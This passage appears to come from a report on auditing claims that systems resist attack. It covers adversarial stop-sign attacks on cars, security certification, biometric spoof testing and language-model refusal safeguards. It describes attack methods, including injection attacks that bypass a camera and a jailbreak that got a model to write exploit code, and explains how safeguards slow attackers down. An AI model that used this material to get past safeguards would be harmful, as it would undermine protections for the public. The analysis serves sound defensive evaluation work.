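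However, they had full access to the classifiers, and they had cropped each frame around the sign by hand. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the same pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the cropping had removed the changes in size and position that a real system has to deal with. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

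Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made three patterns that reliably fooled a detector when inserted digitally into videos. When they printed the patterns and stuck them to a real stop sign, two worked only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, hid the sign from the detector in a drive-by video, although poor contrast with the trees behind the sign may have helped.

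Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, also adapted their attack. They designed it for one detector, YOLO v2, and tried the poster on another, Faster R-CNN, as well. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector failed to recognise the stop sign:

| Alteration and detector | In the laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
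| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The attack succeeded less often outdoors, especially against the detector it wasn't designed for, but it still sometimes worked. Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to later work.

A different objection, from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), is that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and cars must cope with missing signs anyway because some blow over in the wind. This is a good reason to define success for the whole car. If the claim is about collisions, how the car behaves at a junction with a missing sign may matter more than how well its detector resists stickers.

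### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial traffic-sign recognition system. Speed-limit signs altered without access to the car's model consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions. The attack was tested on only one car, so the result doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, and designed each attack on two detectors of their own, without access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign,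 and they ran each combination three times. The cars recognised unaltered signs every time. The attacks worked on all three runs in two combinations and never worked in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models the attacker had no access to.

An attacker would care more about the two successes than about this average. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, so the claim that such attacks fail in use is false for that car. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

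Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and these three cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach gives the car m separate chances to notice a sign, and the attack works on each with probability x, independently of the others. The chances of success are then:

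hiding a real sign: xᵐ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 50% and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%. A tester can therefore infer very little about the whole system from a success rate per frame without knowing how the system combines frames.

One of the hiding attacks, run with full access to a research model, succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% when the sign was 5 to 10 metres away. Wang and colleagues estimated that it would succeed against a car with memory 6.6% of the time. This estimate also assumes that success at one distance is independent of success at another. A pattern that works from 12 metres will probably also work from 11, so multiplying the rates can make the attack look weaker than it is.

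Memory can't explain all the failed attacks either. The car on which two attacks worked has a memory for signs, while the one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on it. They describe memory as one probable factor and don't settle what the others are.

The test conditions limit what the failures show. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, even after three failures in three runs. Wang and colleagues also drove at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. Cars with memory therefore had many more chances to notice the sign than they would in traffic, so the test may have underestimated how often the attacks would work there.

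When an auditor is told that an attack would fail in use, the testers should design the attack for the operating conditions and try it on the complete system, counting each whole approach or visit as one trial. They should also check that the system works normally without the attack. Within the range that the conditions allow, they should choose the light, speed and distance that suit the attacker best, since a real attacker can choose when to attack.

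### Enforced and expected conditions

The operator enforces some operating conditions. For example, the gate locks after three failed tries, a password protects the similarity scores, an officer watches the lane, and an alarm sounds if somebody forces the door. Other conditions are only assumptions the supplier may make, such as that the hall is evenly lit, that travellers stand about a metre from the camera, and that nobody outside the company has a copy of the model.

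An enforced condition can count as a control because testers can attack it and measure how often it fails. Nothing enforces an expected condition such as good lighting. Even if the light was good throughout a three-week test, a lamp could still fail in the fourth week. The operator has to monitor such a condition and decide in advance what to do when it no longer holds.

| Condition at the gate | Type | What the auditor should ask for |
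|---|---|---|
| Three tries per visit | Enforced | Attempts to get a fourth try, for instance by changing lanes |
| No access to similarity scores | Enforced | A search for the scores on every screen and connection |
| Officer watching the lane | Enforced | Unannounced visits in disguise, on busy and quiet shifts |
| Even lighting | Expected | A continuous record of light levels, and a limit at which the gate closes |
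| Distance from the camera | Expected | A record of distances, compared with those in the test |
| Secrecy of the model | Expected | A watch for leaks, and results of attacks with full access |

An operator can turn some expected conditions into enforced ones. If the gate measures the light and won't take a photograph when it is too dark, testers can try to make it take one anyway. Secrecy is harder to enforce, because the operator may never learn of a leak and can't undo it. An enforced condition can also become one that the operator merely expects. If the officer has to watch twelve lanes at once, the claim should use only the detection rate that testers measure with twelve lanes.

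A National Academies committee advising the US Air Force concluded in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, because these have the usual protections of secure computer systems. The committee calls limits on access, including authentication and limits on the rate of requests, the first line of defence. This is expert judgement, and the committee reports no attack trials to support it. The committee also warns that attackers can develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it on the protected one. Wang and colleagues hid a stop sign from a production car this way, without needing the access that such limits restrict.

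The committee also suggests a way to test a monitor, a program that watches a model for abnormal behaviour. Testers simulate an attack that makes the model fail and check whether the monitor detects the failure. At the gate, they could temporarily install a model that accepts everybody and measure how long someone takes to raise the alarm.

### When two checks fail together

Operators rarely rely on a single control. Berghoff and colleagues advise combining measures on several levels, because an adaptive attacker may get around any single published defence. Suppose the gate has a mask detector and an officer, and each misses 5% of disguised visitors. It is tempting to multiply:

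0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

This is correct only if the two failures are independent. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(officer misses, given that the detector missed)

The second factor is 5% if a disguise that beats the detector is no more likely than any other to beat the officer. If every disguise that beats the detector also beats the officer, the factor is 100%, and the two checks together miss 5% of disguises, the same as either check alone. That is twenty times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying 5% by 5%.

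There are good reasons to expect attacks to defeat several checks together. A very realistic silicone mask may fool both a camera and a person. An officer who sees a green light may look less carefully. Two programs that analyse the same photograph share any weakness in the camera. An attacker can also search for a pattern that fools both programs, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 with a classifier and a detector meant to catch attacks on it.

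The majority vote over video frames has the same weakness, since each frame serves as another check. If a car has an independent 5% chance of misreading each frame, a majority of three frames is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But Lu and colleagues themselves observed that a detector's ordinary errors are quite random while an attack's effects are quite consistent, so voting removes ordinary errors much better than those caused by an attack.

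Separate tests can't determine how often a disguise gets past both the detector and the officer. If the supplier tests the detector with one set of disguises and the border agency tests its officers with another, nobody learns whether the same disguise would get past both. In a joint test, every disguise is tested against both checks. Suppose that in 2,000 disguised visits the detector misses 100 and the officer misses 100. If the failures were independent, about 5 visitors would get past both. If 60 do, the combined rate is 3%, and the officer is missing 60% of the disguises that get past the detector.

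A joint test with no successful attacks would need about 1,200 visits to support a combined rate of at most 0.25% at 95% confidence. Testers can save effort by collecting visits in which the detector fails, then measuring how often the officer also fails. If the officer misses 5 of 100, the upper confidence bound on the officer's miss rate is about 10%. Taking the detector's 5% failure rate as known, the combined rate is then at most about 0.5%. The visits again have to be independent.

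Even a valid joint rate is an average over the disguises tested, but the claim about the gate is about the best permitted attack. Testers should therefore also design disguises specifically to get past both checks, and measure the best of these separately.

### A fixed rule around a learned model

Some controls don't depend on how well a model resists attacks. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied software that learns from past decisions who may use which files and services. A small fixed program stands between the model and the lock. It holds a list of requests that the system must never grant, and works as follows:

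- If the request is on the list, refuse it or pass it to a person, whatever the model's answer is.
- Otherwise, carry out the model's answer.

The rule holds for the requests it covers even if an attacker controls the model completely, because the model's answer has no effect. It changes nothing for other requests. The proof is short, but it assumes that the program has no errors, that every request passes through it and that it receives correct data.

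Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried the rule on two access policies based on real case studies. Without it, the models granted 41% of the covered requests under the first policy and 21% under the second, but with it they granted none. Under the first policy, the rule covered only 4.2% of all possible requests, so the share of forbidden requests that the whole system granted fell only from about 30% to 28%. These requests were chosen at random, whereas an attacker would choose ones that the rule doesn't cover.

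Wrong input data is the other remaining risk. If ε is the share of covered requests that wrong or missing data hide from the rule, then

P(system grants a request, given that the rule should cover it) ≤ ε

The system reaches this limit if the model grants everything that gets past the rule. In a simulation with an invented policy, missing data had the worst effect, hiding 59.8% of the covered requests. A model that granted everything then let all of these through, while an honestly trained one let through 2.8%. The 59.8% depends on how much data the simulation removed, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Still, an operator who wants to rely on the rule has to protect the data as carefully as the rule. The operator could also make the rule refuse whenever data is missing, but this would turn away some legitimate users.

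The list can also be wrong. One of the two researchers turned 23 restrictions in the written policies into rules, and 16 of these also refused requests that the policies allow. For example, one sentence lets only the sales department view invoices, but another lets auditors read them. When Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati installed all the unchecked rules for the first policy, the system granted only 8% of forbidden requests instead of 30%, but it also refused 54% of legitimate ones. An auditor who counted only successful attacks would prefer this version. Other rules, written by language models, covered no requests at all, so they could neither refuse legitimate requests nor stop attacks. An auditor should therefore check both what each rule blocks and what it allows.

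A rule of this kind could keep the border gate shut for any passport on the list of stolen documents, however closely the traveller's face matches the photo. No disguise can help someone who presents a listed passport, as long as the gate reads the number correctly and the list is up to date. But a cousin who willingly lends a passport won't report it stolen. If a borrowed passport was already the best way through, the rule does not lower the maximum success rate.

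## How do certification schemes grade resistance to attack?

In many established certification schemes, evaluators look for attacks that work and grade the effort each one takes, using a measure called attack potential, rather than estimating how probable a successful attack is. A product passes if every working attack they find takes more effort than the attacker assumed for that certificate could make. EU law on cybersecurity certification also grades assurance by attackers' capability. As the European standards body ETSI summarises it in *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), "substantial" assurance concerns attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assurance concerns those with significant ones.

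### Common Criteria attack potential

The Common Criteria are an international framework for certifying the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. The framework's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives the rules for evaluators. Vulnerability analysis has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the developer chooses which to aim for. At the second level, evaluators search for weaknesses without a fixed plan. At the third, they concentrate on parts of the design that worry them and also read conference papers and theses. At the top two levels, they follow a plan that covers all the design evidence.

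The evaluators list the attacks that are possible in the product's operational environment and score each of them on paper. Where necessary, they carry out an attack to confirm or disprove the analysis. The score is the sum of the points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
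| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack is not exploitable) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

For every attack that works, the evaluators then look up the total:

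| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |

A product fails if even one attack succeeds with a point total too low for the level the developer aimed for, however many other attacks the product resisted. For example, a product evaluated at AVA_VAN.5 fails if an attack worth 21 points succeeds.

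The scoring table has no row for motivation. The Common Criteria methodology explains that the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from the attackers' motivation, except in extreme cases. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer decides which level to aim for.

A small chance of success per try can affect the score by making an attack take longer. The methodology's example is a terminal that asks for a number of at least four digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 are forbidden, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible four-digit numbers, and each guess has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of success. The terminal locks after six failures but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can try 60 numbers an hour without locking it. On average, they need 2,513 tries, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment can manage that within days, so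 the attack scores one point and the terminal would fail at every level.

### Scoring an attack on the border gate

Suppose evaluators find that spectacles with a certain printed pattern get an impostor through the border gate in one visit out of five. They might score the attack as follows:

| Factor | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks to design and test the pattern | 4 |
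| Expertise | An expert who can adapt published attacks | 6 |
| Knowledge | An installation manual that airports receive under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Practice visits on five different days | 4 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer and a colour printer | 0 |
| Total | Moderate | 17 |

This attack scores 17 points, so it would not stop the gate from meeting AVA_VAN.3, which requires resistance only to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. The evaluators would record the spectacles as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attacker can't exploit. But the attack succeeds one time in five, which is 200 times the limit in the border agency's claim. If the agency's threat model includes an expert with three weeks to spare, the claim is false even though the gate has passed, so a certificate at this level supports the claim only if the agency's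 attackers are weaker than that expert.

The success rate affects the total only if failed tries use up the attacker's time or access. If one try in five succeeds, an impostor has a better than even chance of getting through within four visits, so the rate hardly affects the total. At 1 in 1,000, they would need about 700 visits for an even chance, and officers would probably notice somebody the gate kept rejecting. Evaluators could then rate the window of opportunity as "none", which rules the attack out. The Common Criteria methodology has a similar example, in which regular patrols stop an attacker from spending the required two weeks with a product. It adds that this reasoning doesn't apply if the attacker can reach the product over a network.

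Scoring each attack separately can also make a product look stronger than it is. According to the methodology, one weakness may make another easier to exploit, so several attacks that each score high may together justify a lower rating.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The standard scoring gives one total for finding an attack and carrying it out. Smartcard evaluators score the two phases separately and add the results, because criminals can share instructions once somebody has worked them out. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, assumes that one attacker develops the method and writes it down, and a different attacker follows it on another card. Time counts for more in the second phase. Spending between a day and a week scores 2 points for finding an attack and 4 for repeating it, and spending less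 than an hour scores 0 in either phase.

This distinction would be useful for machine-learning systems, since an adversarial pattern is easy to copy. The spectacles took three weeks to design, but someone who downloads the pattern can print it in minutes. ENISA describes an extreme case in which the first attack reveals a secret master key common to all the cards, so repeating the attack earns no points. A pattern that opened every gate using the supplier's model would be much like a master key.

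Under the smartcard rules, testing a new chip from scratch at AVA_VAN.5, a high grade, should take about three person-months. Evaluators rarely spend longer than that on attacks, so they may have to extrapolate how long a slower attack would take. ENISA allows this only if analysis or measurements support it, and explicitly excludes intuition and lucky successes.

### Tests with fake faces and fingers

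Biometric systems are the clearest example of machine-learning systems that laboratories already certify against attack. In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake to the sensor, such as a printed photograph or a silicone fingerprint. ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), sets out how to test systems against such attacks and report the results, but leaves others to set the pass marks. A related standard, ISO/IEC (2020), applies the Common Criteria to the same kind of attack.

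ISO/IEC explain in the standard's introduction why the usual biometric statistics don't apply to tests with fakes. Testers can measure accuracy with volunteers who represent the users, and another such group would give similar error rates. But they can't draw a representative sample of fakes, because almost any material that can hold a fingerprint might work. Current materials alone give tens of thousands of types of fake finger, counting differences in age, thickness, moisture and mixture. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and ISO/IEC warn that the error rates still wouldn't apply to the next set of new materials.

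An average over several types of fake can also favour the wrong system. In an example from the standard, one system detects every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. A second system catches 85% of each type. The first system has the higher average, but anyone who discovers the tenth type can defeat it every time, so it is the better choice only if something stops attackers from using that type.

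The FIDO Alliance's separate limit for each type avoids this problem. The alliance also simplifies attack potential into three levels. It drops knowledge of the product and window of opportunity, because anyone can buy a phone to practise on, and adds how hard it is to obtain the victim's face or fingerprint. This simplification would suit a border gate less well, since few people can buy one. For faces, the levels are:

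| Level | Attacker | Examples | Types tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A layman with up to a day and standard equipment | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone, cheap deepfake made from one photograph | 6 |
| B | A proficient person with up to a week | Paper mask, video of the victim, cheap deepfake made from several images | 8 |
| C | Experts with more than a week and special equipment | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face, sophisticated deepfake | 0 |

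The laboratory makes 150 presentations per type, as under the 2021 rules, or 2,100 for all 14 types. It also checks that the fakes are good enough, for instance by showing that a different system without fake detection accepts them. This is a positive control, because a system might reject a badly made mask only because it doesn't look like the victim. Four of the eight Level B types must be tailored to the technology under test, so the attacks are at least partly adaptive.

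In the FIDO Alliance's 2025 rules, the pass marks depend on the certificate:

| Certificate | Successes allowed for each type | Successes allowed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric login, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 22 of 150 (15%) | No separate limit |
| Biometric login, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 10 of 150 (7%) | No separate limit |
| Remote face check against an identity document | 10 of 150 (7%) | 84 of 2,100 (4%) |

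Under the 15% limit, the system with the blind spot in ISO/IEC's example would fail, and the one that catches 85% of every attack type would pass. These limits are far looser than the border gate's 1 in 1,000. They also apply to the observed rate, so a system could pass with 22 successful attacks in 150 presentations. Even if the presentations were independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 20% at 95% confidence.

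Laboratories switch off the limit on repeated tries during certification, so the result is a fake's chance of success per transaction. In use, a remote face check may allow up to five transactions. If a fake succeeds 7% of the time and the tries are independent, its chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. With a 15% success rate, it would be about 56%. A buyer therefore needs to know both the pass mark and the number of tries the finished product allows.

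Other laboratory tests follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 without FIDO's rules, and often have numbered levels that limit the time and money testers may spend on each fake. Didit, an identity-checking company, describes a Level 1 test by the laboratory iBeta with six volunteers and six types of fake. The testers tried each type ten times per volunteer, making 360 attempts in all. If every attempt in a test of that size failed and the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be 0.8% averaged over types, but 4.9% for any single type.

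The meaning of a result also depends on which part of the system was tested. A test of fake detection alone measures whether the software recognises a mask as a mask. iBeta (2022) describes FIDO's procedure as a full-system test, in which an attack succeeds only if the system accepts the fake as the enrolled person. The full-system result is the relevant one for the border gate, because a mask that looks real but doesn't resemble the enrolled person won't open the gate.

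### What a biometric pass leaves out

FIDO certification doesn't test Level C attacks, so a certified face system may never have been tested against a silicone mask. Some laboratories offer more demanding tests at Level 3. But the testing laboratory BixeLab cautions that the attack instruments, test method and implementation all limit what a result means (Biometric Update, *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, February 2026). Passing a test with one set of masks doesn't certify a system against masks in general.

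The developer also knows which fakes to expect, because FIDO laboratories must send it the recipes, procedures and materials for them well in advance. This helps both sides agree on a fair test, but it also lets the developer train its detector on those materials, an advantage it doesn't have against real attackers, who don't disclose their recipes.

The standard's scope excludes attacks that don't take place at the sensor (ISO/IEC, 2023), such as injection attacks, in which somebody bypasses the camera and feeds a video straight into the software. The FIDO Alliance requires suppliers of remote face checks to document their protection against injection, but the laboratory checks only the documentation. This is a serious gap for checks on people's own phones, though it matters less at a gate where the operator controls the camera and its cables. In February 2026, Biometric Update reported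 an expert's view that detection of presentation attacks is now fairly mature and that the industry's main fear is injection attacks.

Separate tests for injection attacks are still in development. The company Unissey reported compliance with a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, in late 2024, but Biometric Update reported in 2025 that the international equivalent was still a working draft. Injection also suits a different form of evidence from fake faces, because a fake face may work in one try out of twenty, whereas an injection route, once open, may work every time. Speaking to Biometric Update about the international project, Hughes contrasted the computer-security tester's question, "did I get in or not?", with the large statistical tests common in biometrics.

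All these tests could miss the border gate's most ordinary threat, an impostor who deliberately picks a lookalike's passport. A man who borrows his cousin's passport, for example, presents his own face, so the test for fakes doesn't cover him. The accidental-match test covers people who make no effort to resemble anybody, and FIDO advises laboratories to leave identical twins out of it. The border agency would have to add its own test for this attack.

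### Vehicles and medical devices

Carmakers use effort grades to rank risks. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, they rate the feasibility of each attack as high, medium, low or very low. One accepted method uses the same five factors as the Common Criteria, so an attack that takes a lot of effort has low feasibility. Carmakers then combine feasibility with the severity of the harm. A carmaker might accept an easy attack that only changes the radio station, and spend its money on preventing a harder one that affects the brakes. By contrast, a product fails a Common Criteria evaluation if an easy attack defeats any of its stated security requirements.

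The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises manufacturers to assess how exploitable a weakness is instead of how likely an attack is, because they can't reliably predict what attackers will do from past incidents. If an attack on an insulin pump would be easy, the manufacturer can't discount it just because nobody has tried it. Exploitability depends on the assumed attacker and conditions of use, so manufacturers still need a threat model.

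### The draft European standard for AI systems

The EU's draft standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, prEN 18282, is organised mainly by type of attack rather than by strength of attacker. It is meant to help providers comply with Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026, and the text may still change. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, almost eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply. Following the published standard will create a presumption of compliance only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

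A provider following the draft first describes the operating and deployment circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats and determines which risks matter. The provider selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. Another clause covers generative models, including language models. The clauses on adversarial testing cover the choice of attacks, test design and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and a separate clause covers acceptance criteria.

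The draft's stated scope includes objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, which is much closer to a testable requirement than the word "resilient" in the Act. But if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also state that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

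The draft treats "likelihood" and "probability" as the same thing and allows people to describe it in general terms as well as in numbers, so a provider could call the probability of an attack "low" without measuring a rate. The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which hardly describes brightly patterned spectacles. The broader term "model evasion" seems to cover them, since it refers to any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. An auditor should check that a provider's tests cover this broader category.

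### Judgement, and attacks that get easier

Effort grades depend heavily on expert judgement, so they are less precise than they look. The Common Criteria methodology describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for different technologies. A small change of opinion can move an attack into another band. If the designer of the spectacles needed access to the gate over a full month, the window of opportunity would be rated difficult and the total would rise from 17 to 23, which is High. If another evaluator thought a proficient person could do the work and found the manual on the internet, the total would fall to 11, which is Enhanced-Basic, and the gate would fail AVA_VAN.3.

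The schemes make the evaluators' judgement open to challenge. In smartcard evaluations, the laboratory gives its reasons for each rating, the developer can dispute them, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. Industry experts also help write the detailed guidance, which makes laboratories more consistent. This is a good answer to the charge that scores are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that attacks with higher scores are less common, and consistent evaluators can all be wrong about a new kind of attack.

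Grades also go out of date as tools improve, and AI tools can reduce the time and skill an attack needs. Suppose the gate stays the same, but a new program lets a layman design the spectacles within a week. Elapsed time falls from 4 points to 1 and expertise from 6 to 0, so the total drops from 17 to 8. The attack is now rated Basic, and the gate fails at every level.

Such shifts have happened with deepfakes. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its Level A and B tests in 2023. Its current rules place videos made from a single photograph with a cheap tool in Level A, the easiest level, while more sophisticated deepfakes remain in Level C. Attacks on machine-learning defences are also getting easier. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a language model broke some published defences on its own.

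Certification schemes have ways to account for changes in attacks and technology. The FIDO Alliance expects to revise its levels as knowledge of attacks spreads. According to Biometric Update, iBeta redefines the types of attack before each test to suit the level and application. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators who reuse an earlier result when assessing a combined product must reconsider a known weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. When somebody invents a new type of attack on smartcards, certification bodies set a date after which the time and expertise spent developing it no longer count towards the score. From then on, evaluators assume attackers already have the method.

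These updates help with the next evaluation but do not change a certificate a laboratory issued last year. A better attack can also make a measured success rate obsolete. With effort grades, readers can at least see which assumption has failed, provided the report lists the points for each factor. In the spectacles example, 10 of the 17 points came from time and expertise, which AI tools can reduce. The other 7 came from the restricted manual and the practice visits, which the airport can control. The resistance of two products with the same grade may therefore decline at very different rates, so an auditor should ask for the separate scores as well as the total.

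## How is the claim tested for language models that must refuse dangerous requests?

A tester at the border gate can tell whether an attack has succeeded by whether the gate opens. With a language model, a successful attack produces an answer that gives somebody dangerous help, for instance with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. To prevent this, developers train the model to refuse and run classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block suspicious ones. An attacker can send any text, so testers can't list the types of attack as they could list masks and printed glasses for the gate.

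Attacks on language models are also easier to share. Somebody who gets past the safeguards can post the method online, where thousands of others can copy it with little skill. Researchers call an attack that works on most dangerous requests of a given kind a universal jailbreak, or a reusable attack. For people who copy attacks, the chance of success depends mostly on whether anybody has found such an attack and how quickly the developer blocks it.

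### Deciding what counts as a success

An answer may begin with a refusal and then give the dangerous details anyway, or it may sound willing but contain nothing useful. Testers therefore have to judge the content, and they may agree about what a model wrote but disagree about whether it matters.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls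 on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The Amazon researchers refuted the claim that the safeguards block everything they are set to block, but not the claim that attackers can't get dangerous help that is unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale that grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far the attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An attack that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0, whatever its other scores. A severe attack can therefore become harmless a few years later, once ordinary tools can do as much, so testers should fix the date of the comparison along with the criterion.

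Who applies the criterion also matters. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic had rejected another researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to the company, some of the outputs came from a different model and the others contained only publicly available information. Both objections may be correct, but Anthropic was judging whether an attack on its own product had worked.

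### A safety case based on time

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer claims that releasing the model with safeguards adds less than a threshold amount of expected harm per year, even if some attacks succeed, because getting past the safeguards takes more time than most attackers are willing to spend.

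The developer first defines the attacker. In the example, this is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause harm. Experts must also judge, from tests of the model's abilities, that the model adds no significant risk in any other way, such as by helping skilled groups.

Next, the developer measures how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Specialists write a set of dangerous requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Testers try to get them answered, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The results are plotted as a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. The testers can use any wording, take the requests in any order and collect attacks from the internet. The developer pays them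 for successes and doesn't let them own shares in the company, since shareholders would lose money if their own attacks delayed a release. Account bans would keep interrupting the search, so whenever a real user would have lost an account, the developer lets the tester continue and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new one.

The developer then combines these curves with estimates of how long attackers persist. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the average damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time t that attackers invest, and p(t) the chance of success after that time. The expected damage per year is

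R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the added risk. (The formula for the world without the assistant contains a misprint in the paper. It uses the success curve for the *unguarded* assistant, which would make the added risk negative in most cases.) The success curve for the safeguarded assistant comes from

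p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a novice would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded assistant, but takes longer.

Finally, the developer compares the added risk with the threshold and releases the assistant only if the risk is lower. The developer keeps testing after release. If the forecast risk rises towards the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a reusable attack appeared, so a month was enough. They acknowledge that such a case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave harms that take only a few days as an open problem.

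### A worked example

Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and a novice with an unguarded assistant would send it five requests a week. The testers need 16 hours to get past the safeguards for each answer. Five answers therefore take 80 extra hours, or two working weeks, so a week's progress takes three weeks instead of one. Someone who persists for 12 weeks gets as far as they would have in 4 weeks with an unguarded assistant. Experts put the chance of success after 4 weeks with an unguarded assistant at 0.2%.

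| Time invested | Attempts per year | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 36 weeks | 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.13 | 1.66 | 0.26 |

If a success causes £1 billion of damage on average, the safeguarded assistant adds (0.26 − 0.13) × £1 billion, or £130 million, of expected damage a year. The unguarded one would add £1.53 billion. With a threshold of £200 million a year, the developer can release the safeguarded assistant.

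The inputs are of very different quality:

| Input | Invented value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion time per answer | 16 hours | Measured by testers |
| Success with an unguarded assistant | 0% to 10% | Tests of the model's abilities, plus expert judgement |
| Success without an assistant | 0% to 1% | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year | 100 | Expert judgement (weak) |
| Time attackers invest | 3 to 36 weeks | Expert judgement (weak) |
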